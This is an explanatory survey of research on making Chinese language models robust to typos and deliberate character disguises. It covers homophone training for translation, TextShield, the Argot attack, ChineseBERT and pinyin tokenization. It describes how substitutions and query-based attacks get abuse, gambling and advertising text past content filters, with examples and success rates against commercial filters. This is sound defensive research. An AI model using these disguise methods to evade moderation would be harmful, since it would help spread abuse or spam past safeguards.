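# Training language models to withstand character errors and disguises in Chinese and other non-Latin scripts

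## How Chinese characters are mistyped and disguised

Chinese uses a logographic script, whose characters stand for units of meaning rather than single sounds. Many characters sound or look alike, so a writer can substitute one for another, by accident or on purpose, and people will usually still understand the sentence. Language models, the programs that classify, search and answer text, often misjudge these altered sentences. Since 2018 researchers have tried to train models that keep working on altered Chinese, relying heavily on computer-generated errors because real ones are expensive to collect and label. The main open question is whether such training carries over to the mistakes people really make and the tricks they use to get past a filter.

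### Characters and their sounds

The visible shape of a character is called its glyph. Its smallest part is the stroke, a single movement of the pen. Strokes form components, which form characters. The character 字 ("character") consists of a roof, 宀, above a child, 子, each written with three strokes. In more than half of the common characters, one component hints at the meaning and another at the sound. 江 (jiāng, "river") has the water component 氵 on the left and 工 (gōng) on the right, which hints at the sound less well today than it once did. A few hundred components make up thousands of characters, so many characters look nearly the same. For example, 已 (yǐ, "already") and 己 (jǐ, "self") differ only in how far one stroke rises.

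A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters, spells the syllable's opening consonant, vowels and any final nasal, and marks its tone, or pitch pattern. Mandarin has four tones, and changing the tone can change the word. The medical review *Dyslexia and dysgraphia of primary progressive aphasia in Chinese* gives the example of *nian*, which can mean "pick up" (拈, niān), "year" (年, nián), "oust" (撵, niǎn) or "miss" (念, niàn).

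Mandarin has far fewer syllables than characters. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) count about 418 syllables, or 1,298 with tones, for 3,500 common characters and some 13,000 in all. That is an average of more than eight common characters per toneless syllable. Even with its tone specified, *jiā* can stand for any of over 20 characters, including 家 ("family"), 加 ("plus") and 佳 ("good").

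Homophones are characters or words that sound alike. Strictly, two characters with different tones are not homophones, but many studies ignore tone, which has some basis in how people read. In an experiment in *Native and non-native lexical processing in Mandarin*, native speakers saw two characters in succession and judged whether they were pronounced the same. They found it extremely hard to reject pairs that differed only in tone, such as 区 (qū) and 去 (qù), and much easier to reject pairs that differed in the vowel.

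### Typing, speech recognition and image recognition

Many everyday errors come from typing. A writer enters pinyin letters, the input method (the program that turns letters into characters) lists the matching words, and the writer picks one. Typists usually leave out the tone, as the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) points out, so the list mixes characters with different tones. *CSCD-NS* (Hu, Meng and Zhou, 2022) reproduces a post from the Chinese social network Weibo about the basketball player Yi Jianlian, in which the writer picked 效力与 instead of 效力于, "plays in", before the name of the league. Both final characters are typed *yu*, but 于 (yú) means "in" and 与 (yǔ) means "and".

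Hu and colleagues had native speakers check 40,000 Weibo sentences for errors of this kind. In over 97% of the errors, the pinyin of the wrong character matched that of the right one or differed from it by a single letter. In 49.4% the result was another valid Chinese word, about twice the share in older collections of learners' essays. The input method accounts for much of this, since it ranks candidates by how well they fit the text already on the screen and seldom offers nonsense. One learner's essay had 错勿 for 错误 ("mistake"), which sounds the same, but a typist would have trouble producing 错勿 in context with any input method. A detection program trained partly on learners' errors chose which sentences the native speakers saw, so the collection probably has too few of the errors that such a program misses.

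Shape plays a larger part in an older count. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) repeats figures from 2011 that link 83% of spelling errors to similar sound, 48% to similar shape, and 35% to both. The categories overlap because two characters with the same sound component often look alike. Hu and colleagues did not label shape, so their 97% does not contradict the older count. When the error comes from shape alone, the two characters typically share a component. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of search queries, gives the example of 狍 (páo, "roe deer") for 狗 (gǒu, "dog").

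Speech recognisers typically err by choosing a wrong character that sounds like the right one. In an example from Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *A Hybrid Approach to Automatic Corpus Generation for Chinese Spelling Check*, a recogniser turned 仅 (jǐn, "only") into 尽 (jìn). More training makes such errors rarer, but those that remain are more often homophones. Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026), in *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers on different amounts of Mandarin speech. With ten hours of speech, only 13% of the wrong characters from their basic system had the same pinyin as the right one, ignoring tone. With the full training set, the share was about 50%, and it ranged from 49% to 54% across all six of their systems. A typical error is 之 (zhī) for 至 (zhì).

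Speech recognisers make the most errors on rare words, because they tend to choose the more frequent spelling. In *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a character error rate of 2.19% on common homophones and 13.56% on uncommon ones for the recogniser Qwen3-ASR.

Image recognition, which turns a picture of text into characters, confuses characters that look alike, whether or not they sound alike. Wang and colleagues blurred part of the image of a character and passed it to Google's recognition program Tesseract, which read 粟 (sù, "millet") as 栗 (lì, "chestnut"). Some of the program's answers looked nothing like the original, so the researchers discarded a pair if turning one character into the other meant adding, removing or changing more than a quarter of the two characters' combined number of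 strokes. Since they blurred the images on purpose, and Tesseract still read some of them correctly, the experiment shows what kind of error to expect from image recognition but not how often it happens on clean print.

People overlook many of these swaps. Three native-speaking students checked 300 of the resulting sentences and missed more than a quarter of the speech recognition errors and more than a quarter of the image recognition errors. All three missed 部分 ("part") in place of 不分 ("not separate"), two very common words that both sound like *bufen*.

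### Types of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the characters of a text that leaves it readable to people. *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a Chinese model trained to resist such changes. The examples below show the main types using a harmless sentence from that paper, 科比的精神值得永远学习, "Kobe's spirit is worth studying forever". They change only the name of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, which Chinese writes by sound with 科 (kē, "branch of study") and 比 (bǐ, "compare").

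| Type | The name becomes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone | 克比 | 克 (kè, "gram") replaces 科 (kē); the tone differs |
| Similar shape | 科此 | 此 (cǐ, "this") replaces 比 (bǐ) |
| Character split | 禾斗匕匕 | Each character breaks into its two components |
| Pinyin | kebi | Latin letters without tone marks replace the characters |
| Pinyin altered again | keb1 | The digit 1 then replaces the letter i |

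The split works because both characters have left and right halves that are characters themselves. In a line of print, 禾斗 looks like 科 with loose spacing. A character whose outer part encloses the inner one, such as 国 ("country"), does not split as neatly.

A single word can also combine several changes, as in *keb1*. Su and colleagues give the example of 蜗壳 (wōké), literally "snail shell", which imitates the sound of 我科 (wǒ kē), another name for Bryant. Only readers who know that name will understand it, so a text's readability depends partly on the reader. Plain homophone swaps are easier to follow. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) asked four volunteers to rate Chinese texts altered by different methods. On the texts from a sentiment test, homophone swaps scored highest for both preserving meaning and fluency.

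### What reaches the model

An ordinary language model for text receives neither the sound of a character nor a picture of it. A tokenizer cuts the text into units called tokens and gives each its index number, and the model looks up the vector (a list of numbers) it has learned for that index. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* that many Chinese models treat every character as one indivisible token. The index numbers of the similar-sounding 科 and 克 are then no more related than those of 科 and 鱼 ("fish"). The vectors reflect the contexts in which each character appeared in the training text, which are science and school subjects for 科 and weights and measures for 克. A model may still learn some pronunciation indirectly, from puns or dictionaries in that text.

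Other tokenizers merge frequent character sequences into single tokens, which can make the problem worse. If 科比 has its own token, 克比 is split into two other tokens, and the token for the name no longer appears in the input.

Character errors do less damage and are easier to detect in alphabetic scripts than in Chinese. Replacing the last letter of "basketball" with the digit 1 leaves nine of the ten characters intact and in order, whereas one substitution in a two-character Chinese name removes half the word. Typos also cause problems for English models, since their tokenizers may split a misspelt word into odd pieces, but some of those pieces often match the correct word. A spelling checker can also flag "basketbal1" because no dictionary has it. Chinese input methods offer only real characters, so only the context shows that one is wrong.

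Speech has the same problem. Qian and colleagues point out that a Mandarin character has only one to four sounds, so getting one wrong easily produces another valid syllable, while an English word with one wrong sound usually has enough correct ones left for software to repair it. Korean and Arabic letters do record sounds, and text in those scripts goes wrong in other ways.

### Accidents and evasion

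An adversarial example is a perturbed text that makes a model answer wrongly. Su and colleagues apply the term to both innocent typos and deliberate disguises, which is reasonable when considering the effect on the model, since both can produce the same wrong answer. But the two come about very differently. Obfuscation is deliberate perturbation intended to prevent software from recognizing the meaning.

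Typos occur wherever the typist's attention lapses. A sentence seldom contains more than one (the faulty Weibo sentences averaged 1.09), and the input method makes the error look plausible. Someone trying to get an insult or an advertisement past a filter instead alters the word that would trigger it, may combine several changes, and can try again until the message goes through. They can also use forms that no typing error would produce, such as 禾斗匕匕.

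Some deliberate substitutions are playful rather than hostile. Jin and colleagues study homophones used as jokes, such as the English words "young poor" for 杨浦 (Yángpǔ), a district of Shanghai. The speech recognition model Qwen3-ASR had a character error rate of 15.2% on the punning words. This figure is rough because it comes from only 80 recordings in a synthetic voice.

The difference matters for training because the simplest way to make artificial errors is to pick a replacement at random from a list of homophones or look-alikes. This method produces the improbable 错勿 as readily as the natural 效力与, and it doesn't account for which words a person would want to hide.

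### Terms for training and testing

Many of the models in this research are pretrained encoders. An encoder turns a text into vectors that represent its content, and pretraining means learning from large amounts of raw text before training on any particular task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by guessing hidden words. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked as positive or negative. Si and colleagues pretrained models on 2.3 gigabytes of encyclopedia text, but their smallest fine-tuning set had only 1,200 examples. A set that small offers little chance to teach a model thousands of possible character swaps.

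Adversarial training adds perturbed or adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. If the sentence about Kobe is labeled positive, the version with 克比 is also labeled positive.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate do not mean much without each other. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unperturbed text, and the attack success rate is the share of those correct answers that an attack turns wrong. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack flips 450 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 50%, and accuracy under attack is 45%. Now suppose adversarial training produces a second model that classifies 800 reviews correctly and loses 320 of them under attack. The attack success rate falls to 40%, but accuracy under attack rises only to 48%, and clean accuracy drops by ten points.

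Many attacks find their changes by querying the model: they submit a text, read off the model's confidence, alter something and submit again. Liu and colleagues first rank the words of a text by importance. They replace each word in turn with a marker for "unknown" and compute

score(word) = 1 − P(original label, with that word blanked out)

where P is the probability that the model assigns. If the model still gives "positive" a probability of 0.93 without one word but only 0.60 without another, the scores are 0.07 and 0.40, and the attack begins with the second word. It tries substitutes there, then moves down the ranking until the answer flips or no words remain.

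Three attacks of this family, all originally for English, serve as standard tests. TextFooler (2019) replaces the most important words with words of similar meaning. TextBugger (2018) mainly changes the letters within important words, for example by deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters or inserting a look-alike. PWWS (2019) substitutes synonyms from a dictionary, in an order based on each word's importance and how far its best synonym lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. Researchers need Chinese resources to use such methods on Chinese text, so Su and colleagues rebuilt TextFooler with Chinese models. TextFooler and PWWS test how well a model handles rewording, so a good result against them is weak evidence that the model can read 克比 or *keb1*.

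## The first defences for Chinese text, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 two research groups independently tried to make Chinese-to-English translation less sensitive to homophones. Both had speech translation in mind, where one program turns speech into characters and a second translates them. Developers usually train the second program on carefully written text, which contains hardly any of the first program's mistakes. *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sentence meaning "This gift is full of affection". The first program wrote 申请 (shēnqǐng, "application") for 深情 (shēnqíng, "deep affection"), and the translation became "This gift contains an application".

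### Homophones in the training data

Li, Xue and colleagues first counted the errors of their own recogniser on about 100 hours of speech. Its error rate was 9.4%, of which wrong characters made up 6.4 points and missing or extra characters the rest, so they decided to imitate wrong characters only. Each time a sentence came up in training, every character had a fixed chance, for example 10%, of giving way to a homophone, while the English translation stayed as it was. Common homophones were likelier replacements than rare ones:

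P(replacement) = count of the replacement ÷ total count of all homophones of the original character

The counts came from the training text, and the weighting imitated the recognisers' tendency to produce frequent spellings. Each draw was new, so the model rarely received the same damaged sentence twice.

Li, Xue and colleagues also added pinyin to the model's input. The model usually has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each character. They gave each pinyin syllable, without its tone, an embedding too, and joined the two end to end. Of the 512 numbers representing each character, 64 came from the character's embedding and 448 from its pinyin embedding. In one real transcript, the recogniser had written 书 (shū, "book") instead of 数 (shù, "number"), which has the same 448 pinyin numbers. The new model correctly translated that a figure had fallen by nearly 90%, while the ordinary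 model's translation said the book was falling.

Li, Xue and colleagues warn against treating a character as equal to its pinyin, because that creates a new ambiguity. Translating from pinyin alone would make homophone errors harmless, but a model that receives only *zhuan* would have to infer whether 砖 (zhuān, "brick") or 专 (zhuān, "special") was meant, even when the writer made no mistake. Pinyin alone would also hide deliberate substitutions, such as 砖家 (roughly "brick expert"), which Chinese internet users write for 专家 ("expert") to mock specialists who talk nonsense.

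They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. They tested on news text, both clean and with one, two or three characters per sentence replaced by homophones. The ordinary model scored 22.62 on the clean text and averaged 19.76 on the damaged versions. With both changes, the model scored 23.20 on the clean text and averaged 22.88 on the damaged versions, a gain of 3.12 points on damaged text.

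Most of that gain came from the altered training data. The pinyin embedding alone raised the score on damaged text only to 20.04, while homophone training alone, at the same 10% replacement rate, raised it to 22.17. Training with frequent characters that need not sound like the original did just as well, at 22.19, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on damaged sentences of any kind. Similar sound made a clear difference only when the model also had the pinyin embedding. Homophone training then reached 22.88, while the best result with frequent characters was 22.08.

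Training on more clean text made the ordinary model better at translating clean text but more sensitive to errors. With 9 million sentence pairs, three wrong characters per sentence lowered its score by 3.95 points. With 80 million, they lowered it by 5.75. The model with both changes lost about half a point.

The other group worked at Baidu. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Joint Textual and Phonetic Embedding*, mixed the two embeddings into one vector instead of joining them:

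input = (1 − β) × character embedding + β × pinyin embedding

Their best setting was β = 0.95, which puts nearly all the weight on sound. It scored 48.91 on clean text, against 45.97 for an ordinary model. At β = 1, with no character information left, the score fell to 45.6, which bears out the warning about ambiguity. (These BLEU scores come from a different test, so they are not comparable with those of Li, Xue and colleagues.)

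Liu, Ma and colleagues also found that homophone training can lower a model's score on clean text. Adding damaged sentences to the training data lowered the ordinary model's score by two points, to 43.94, and the score of the model with β = 0.95 by less than one point. On a test where one in five of the words with homophones had been changed, the same training raised the β = 0.95 model's score from 42.66 to 46.47.

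### From invented errors to real ones

Both groups scored their models only on homophones they had inserted themselves. *Modeling Homophone Noise for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more realistic test set of 850 faulty transcripts from a speech recogniser at the electronics company Xiaomi, translated by a professional. When trained on 1.2 million sentence pairs, an ordinary model scored 18.85 on these transcripts and the two methods from 2018 scored between 22 and 23.5. With 9 million pairs, the ordinary model scored 28.56 and the 2018 methods between 37 and 38.5. Training on inserted homophones therefore also helped with real ones. However, Qin and colleagues had selected only transcripts with at least one homophone error.

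Their own method did even better, at 25.36 and 40.89. A detection program predicts each character of a sentence from the pinyin of the whole sentence. If the written character has too low a probability, the program replaces it with its pinyin. The translation model was trained on such mixtures of characters and pinyin. In 建议所小学, literally "suggest a primary school", the program replaces 议 with *yi*, and the model correctly translates the phrase as "build a primary school". This limits the ambiguity that Li, Xue and colleagues worried about, since only the doubtful characters lose their meaning.

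A later comparison, *Adversarially Improving NMT Robustness to ASR Errors with Confusion Sets* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), was much less favourable to the methods of 2018. It tested them on two kinds of error. When characters were replaced with exact homophones, an ordinary model's score fell from 45.05 to 39.65, while the method of Li, Xue and colleagues still scored 44.87, recovering nearly all of the loss. The second test substituted characters that a real speech recogniser had confused, whether or not they were homophones, such as 先 (xiān, "first") for 身 (shēn, "body"). On these errors the ordinary model scored 39.40 and the method of Li, Xue and colleagues scored 41.42, recovering only about a third of the loss.

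That is roughly what one should expect if only about half of a well-trained recogniser's wrong characters share the pinyin of the right one, as Magoshi and colleagues found. Some of the researchers from 2018 had already tried training on more than exact homophones. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with ASR Errors* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2020) added similar-sounding characters to the training errors and had the model estimate the correct opening consonant of a syllable from its neighbours. In the comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues, this version scored 41.22, no better than plain homophone training.

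Wang, Chen and colleagues trained their own model on the recogniser's actual confusions, and it scored 44.24 on a test made from the same list of confusions. On real transcripts of speech, their model raised the score from 15.51 to 16.66, while an ordinary model given a correct transcript scored 20.48. Real transcripts also have missing and extra characters, which none of this training covered.

### TextShield: repair the text, then classify it

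A filter for abuse or pornography has to handle errors that people make on purpose. One advertisement on the messaging service WeChat used 茄莪薇芯 for 加我微信, "add me on WeChat". The first three characters are the intended ones with a grass component on top. The fourth also has this component, but it replaces 信 because the two sound alike. Li, Du and colleagues (2020) reproduce this example in *TextShield*, which describes a defence they developed with the technology company Alibaba.

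TextShield argues that adversarial training alone is unlikely to be enough. Chinese has more than 50,000 characters and people can alter each in several ways, so a retrained classifier would keep meeting changes it wasn't trained on. TextShield instead tries to undo the disguise before the text reaches the classifier. It then represents each character so that any that are still disguised have representations close to those of the originals.

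The first component is a translation model from Chinese to Chinese. It takes a perturbed text x and looks for the output y = y₁y₂… with the highest probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × …

where each factor is the probability of the next character, given the perturbed text and the output so far. From 远离堵搏, which is nearly meaningless, it should produce 远离赌博, "keep away from gambling". Since the output can be shorter than the input, the model can also delete a stray symbol or turn pinyin back into characters.

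For each filtering task, Li, Du and colleagues generated 2 million pairs of perturbed and original texts, half from film comments and half from the posts that the filter was meant to screen. They used six kinds of change: homophones, look-alikes, split characters, pinyin (sometimes misspelt), meaningless symbols inserted into words, and traditional forms of simplified characters.

Each character of the repaired text then receives three embeddings. The semantic embedding is the usual kind, learned from context. For the glyph embedding, the program draws the character as a 24-by-24-pixel image, and a small image-processing network turns the image into a vector. For the phonetic embedding, the program converts the text to pinyin and learns a vector for each syllable from the neighbouring syllables. 赌 and 堵 have different semantic vectors because their meanings differ, but they look alike and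 are both pronounced *dǔ*.

The last step combines the three embeddings. Li, Du and colleagues tried joining them at the start and feeding the result to a single network. They also tried running each embedding through its own network and joining the outputs just before the decision. Neither method was consistently better. They tested both with two classifiers common at the time: TextCNN, which detects informative short sequences of characters, and BiLSTM, which processes a text in both directions.

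#### Results under attack

The data came from Chinese social media and covered two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography, with 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal posts for each. The posts averaged about 40 characters, and none contained a disguised word. For the attack, Li, Du and colleagues adapted TextBugger to Chinese by giving it the six kinds of change above, and let it make up to four changes per text. The attack could query the whole system, including the repair step. For comparison, they put two spelling correctors, the open-source program Pycorrector and Baidu's TextCorrector service, in front of the plain classifier.

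The table gives TextCNN's results on the abuse task, with a separate network for each embedding. The last column covers posts that real users disguised with at most three changes.

| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Users' disguised posts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 88% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| With Pycorrector | 84% | 83.0% | 50.6% |
| With TextCorrector | 85% | 78.6% | 48.5% |
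| With the three embeddings | 87% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| With the repair model | 87% | 37.5% | 86.9% |
| With both (TextShield) | 88% | 21.9% | 92.0% |

Combining the defences in the first two columns raises accuracy under attack from about 12% to 69%, without lowering accuracy on clean text. The repair model contributes most of the gain. The spelling correctors barely help, and they lower clean accuracy because they sometimes change a toxic word into a harmless one. Results on the pornography task and with BiLSTM were similar. Li, Du and colleagues also attacked the commercial filters of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, and succeeded in 81% to 94% of cases.

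The attack success rate makes TextShield look somewhat better than it is, because the attack used the same six kinds of change as the repair model's training. The users' posts are better evidence. For each task, Li, Du and colleagues gathered 2,000 toxic posts with at least one disguised word, and over 98% of the disguises were of these six kinds. Inserted symbols and pinyin were the most common. The artificial errors were therefore fairly close to what people did at the time, which is probably why the protection carried over so well to users' posts.

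The repair model worked less well on users' posts than on artificially perturbed ones. Li, Du and colleagues counted the edits still needed to turn a repaired text into the original. The model reduced that number by almost three quarters on artificially perturbed posts, but by 58% on users' abusive posts and 42% on their pornographic ones. It fixed more than 60% of inserted symbols but fewer than 30% of swaps for a similar-sounding character, and fewer than 20% of those swaps in abusive posts. The classifier often gave the right answer anyway, because one or two repaired words can be enough to recognise an insult.

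The 92% also does not measure false alarms. All the disguised posts were toxic, so a classifier that flagged every text with an odd character would have scored 100%. The clean posts would not have revealed this flaw either, because Li, Du and colleagues had removed all variant words from them. The tests therefore did not measure how TextShield would treat a harmless post with a typo.

### Argot, an attack made for Chinese

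*Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents an automatic attack designed for the Chinese script, which later researchers used to test their defences. Like other attacks that query the model, it starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output. It tries five changes on each word: a synonym, a different order of the characters within the word, a split character, a look-alike and a sound-alike.

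The sound-alikes include pairs that speakers of some regional accents confuse, such as *z* and *zh* or *an* and *ang*. To find look-alikes, Argot replaces, adds or removes a component of the character. It discards results that are not real characters, then uses an image-comparison network to pick the one that looks most like the original. Argot succeeded in 94% to nearly 100% of cases against four sentiment classifiers that were about 90% accurate on unaltered text, and it altered only 9% to 14% of the characters.

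Zhang and colleagues asked 25 native speakers about 50 of the altered texts. The volunteers judged the text comprehensible in 84% of answers and its original label still correct in 91%. But they saw the original beside each altered text, which makes the changes much easier to decipher, so ordinary readers would probably understand fewer of the texts.

They also tried simple defences, which worked far less well than TextShield's. Adding pinyin embeddings to the classifiers lowered Argot's success rate only from 70.1% to 65.4%. Glyph embeddings lowered it from 80.1% to 77.7% when Argot used look-alikes alone. In the TextShield experiments, the embeddings without the repair model had cut the success rate from 86.0% to 62.2%. The attacks and data differ too much to say which result is more typical, but in both sets of experiments most attacks still succeeded against classifiers that had information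 about sound and shape.

### One task at a time

By 2020 there was good evidence that training on artificial errors can teach a model to cope with real errors of the same kind, with little or no loss on clean text. But what a model learned this way was hard to use elsewhere. The translation models' pinyin embeddings were useful only for translation. Only TextShield's repair model can be applied to any Chinese classifier without retraining, although Li, Du and colleagues describe TextShield as a whole that way. The glyph network and the fusion have to be trained together with the classifier, and without them the attack success rate rose from 21.9% to 37.5%.

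A new kind of filter, such as one for spam, would need its own labelled posts. TextShield's classifiers had 16,000 for each task, which was still few compared with the number of possible character swaps. They were also trained from scratch, although BERT was already available. In principle, a pretrained encoder could learn the sounds and shapes of characters from raw text, once for all tasks. Researchers soon built such models with glyph and pinyin input, but tests in *RoChBert* (2022) showed that this input alone added very little robustness. Others linked characters that look or sound alike in a graph, as in *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021), so that a classifier would not have to learn each pair from labelled examples.

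## Pronunciation and shape as model input, 2019 to 2023

Index numbers alone do not relate 科 (kē) to 克 (kè), so the obvious remedy is to include each character's sound and shape in the input. The inputs for 克比 and 科比 (Kobe) then have much in common from the start, which should make it easier for the model to connect the substitute with the original. From 2019 on, researchers tried this with pretrained encoders.

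Information about pronunciation and shape can show a model that two characters are alike, which helps against substitutions. It can also serve the opposite purpose of helping a model tell characters and meanings apart, which raises accuracy on clean text. Researchers built the first general models with such input for this second purpose.

### Glyce and ChineseBERT

The forerunner, *Glyce* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2019), treated characters as pictures to use the hints at meaning that their components carry. Earlier attempts to do this with images had brought little improvement, which Meng and colleagues blamed partly on modern print, because it has lost much of the pictorial content of older writing. They therefore drew each character in eight scripts and styles, starting with the script of ancient bronze inscriptions. 人 ("person") and 入 ("enter") look almost the same today but very different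 in the old scripts. That difference is an advantage for clean text but a disadvantage for handling typos, since a model that has to cope with 入 in place of 人 needs to represent the two similarly.

A small network condenses the pictures of a character into a two-by-two grid, like the squared paper on which beginners practise writing, and then into a vector. With only about 10,000 different characters to learn from, such a network easily memorises its examples. Meng and colleagues countered this by giving it a second job during training, which was to name the character from its picture:

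total error = (1 − λ) × error on the task + λ × error in naming the character

The weight λ decreases during training. On a test of whether two questions have the same meaning, BERT alone was correct 87.5% of the time, BERT with glyph vectors 87.9%, and the full system 88.7%. The naming task again rewards the network for distinguishing characters that look alike. All the tests used clean text.

Glyce attached its glyph vectors to a BERT that had already finished pretraining. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, built shape and sound into the pretraining itself. Their model represents each character by three vectors of equal length:

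- The character embedding is the usual learned vector for the character's index number.
- The glyph embedding comes from three 24-by-24-pixel images of the character in different fonts. A single layer of the network turns all the pixel values into one vector.
- The pinyin embedding comes from the letters of the syllable and a symbol for the tone. A small network passes over this sequence two symbols at a time and keeps the strongest response for each feature.

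For 科 the pinyin network meets the pairs *k-e* and *e-1*, and for 克 it meets *k-e* and *e-4*, so the two pinyin vectors should overlap. A fusion layer then joins the three vectors end to end and compresses them with a learned matrix W:

input = W × [character, glyph, pinyin] + position

In the smaller of the two versions, each vector has 768 numbers, so the matrix reduces 2,304 numbers to 768. An ordinary BERT takes the result as input.

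Sun and colleagues pretrained the model on 4 billion characters from the web, using BERT's method of guessing hidden text. They hid whole words 90% of the time, because a single missing character is often too easy to guess. For example, a model can easily guess 城 ("City") after 紫禁 ("Forbidden").

They added pinyin mainly to distinguish between meanings of the same character, not to handle typos. About 700 of 7,000 common characters have more than one reading, and the meaning often changes with the reading. 乐 means "music" when read *yuè* and "happy" when read *lè*. The index number and the picture are the same in both cases, so only the pinyin, which a separate program infers from the context, distinguishes the two meanings for the model.

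The extra input helped on clean text. In one test, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations, ChineseBERT had an F1 score of 81.65. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed names and false finds. A version pretrained without glyphs scored 80.13, one without pinyin scored 80.48, and one with neither scored 79.76. Sun and colleagues ran no test with altered characters, but Su and colleagues tested ChineseBERT under attack a year later, when they compared it with RoCBert.

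Nothing in the pretraining trained the model to use sound to correct errors. In BERT's method, one in ten of the positions chosen for prediction, or about 1.5% of the text, receives a random character instead of a mask, but that character seldom sounds or looks like the one it replaces.

### Having the information and using it

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, tested whether models like ChineseBERT encode more about the shape and sound of characters than ordinary models do. They trained a small classifier to decide, from the embeddings alone, whether one character contains another, as 称 contains 尔, and whether two characters have the same pinyin apart from tone, as 称 and 程 do.

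ChineseBERT had no advantage on shape. The classifier was right in 75.5% of cases with ChineseBERT's embeddings, 75.2% with plain BERT's and 48.5% with random vectors. BERT had apparently learned a good deal about components from raw text, probably because characters that share a component often have related meanings and appear in similar contexts. On sound, however, the classifier did little better than chance with most models' embeddings but clearly better with ChineseBERT's.

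A second experiment measured whether the models use the information they encode. Zhang and colleagues took sentences with a misspelt character and first hid that character. They kept the cases where the model ranked a wrong candidate above the correct character, which meant that context was not enough. They then showed the model the misspelling and counted how often the correct character moved ahead. This would have happened in about 16% of cases if a model had ignored the misspelling. It happened in 34.6% of cases with BERT and 31.2% with ChineseBERT, even though ChineseBERT encodes pronunciation.

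These figures are for models before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on spelling correction, the share rose to about 92%, but many of the test errors were character pairs that also occurred in the training set. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* compared nine model designs and similarly found that sound and shape help correct spelling if the design combines them sensibly, but that results depend heavily on whether the errors appeared in a model's training data.

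### Sub-character tokenization

Si and colleagues left the model alone and changed the tokenizer. Their method first rewrites the text. In the pinyin version, each character becomes its syllable with the tone, followed by the separator #. Since many characters share a syllable, the standard version also adds an index number that identifies the character. 他, 她 and 它 share the pronunciation *tā*, and their codes would look like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

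| Character | With index | Without index |
|---|---|---|
| 他 ("he") | tā1# | tā# |
| 她 ("she") | tā2# | tā# |
| 它 ("it") | tā3# | tā# |

A standard algorithm for alphabetic text then collects frequent sequences from the rewritten text until it has a vocabulary of 22,675 tokens. A token may be part of a syllable, a character or a whole word. Because this tokenizer can assemble rare characters from pieces, it has room for more words than an ordinary Chinese tokenizer, which has to reserve thousands of entries for single characters. The extra words make the input shorter. In one test, the average news headline shrank from 22 tokens to about 16 with the index and 15 without it. Without the index, fine-tuning on long descriptions of phone apps took 69% of the usual time.

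Characters can also be encoded by shape. One variant writes a letter for each stroke, so 魑 and 魅, which both denote kinds of demon, begin with the same letters, *pszhshpzzn*, because both contain 鬼 ("ghost"). Other variants use the codes of shape-based keyboard input methods, such as Wubi. Different characters rarely share a shape code, but 人 ("person") and 八 ("eight") consist of the same strokes and need an index to tell them apart.

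The pinyin version without an index guarantees that replacing a character with another of the same syllable and tone won't change the model's answer, which no amount of training could guarantee. For example, someone writing 她回来 ("she comes back") might choose the wrong one of the three pronouns pronounced *tā*, but the tokenizer receives *tā#huí#lái#* in every case and produces the same tokens. This holds for any number of such errors, including in words that the model has never seen misspelt. It also holds for some deliberate disguises. 堵搏, from the TextShield experiments, has the same syllables and tones as 赌博 ("gambling"), so the model receives the same input for both.

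#### The test with synthetic typos

Si and colleagues pretrained a separate BERT-style model with each tokenizer, on the same text and with the same settings. They fine-tuned the models on clean examples and then replaced a fixed share of the characters in the test data with random homophones. For example, 意义 ("meaning") can become 异议 ("objection"), since all four characters are pronounced *yì*. The table shows accuracy in percent on TNEWS, where the model sorts news headlines into 15 subjects.

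| Tokenizer | Clean | 7.5% replaced | 15% | 22.5% | 30% | 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per character | 64.10 | 63.09 | 58.96 | 50.91 | 38.33 | 25.20 |
| Frequent character sequences | 64.09 | 62.82 | 57.75 | 48.67 | 36.37 | 25.72 |
| Pinyin with index | 63.68 | 61.95 | 56.67 | 45.22 | 30.71 | 27.53 |
| Pinyin without index | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 |

Results were similar on two other tests. On OCNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the first three tokenizers fell from about 68% to between 36% and 38% at the highest rate, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. On C3, a multiple-choice reading test, they fell from about 53% to between 40% and 44%. The version without an index stayed at 67.91% on OCNLI and 53.65% on C3 at every rate.

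The flat rows follow from the construction, so they are weak evidence about typos outside the laboratory. The error rates are also high. At 7.5%, a 22-character headline has on average between one and two wrong characters, more than a typical faulty Weibo sentence contains. At that rate the ordinary character tokenizer lost one point on TNEWS, 1.7 on C3 and 3.5 on OCNLI. The collapse in the right-hand columns occurs in texts where one character in three is wrong.

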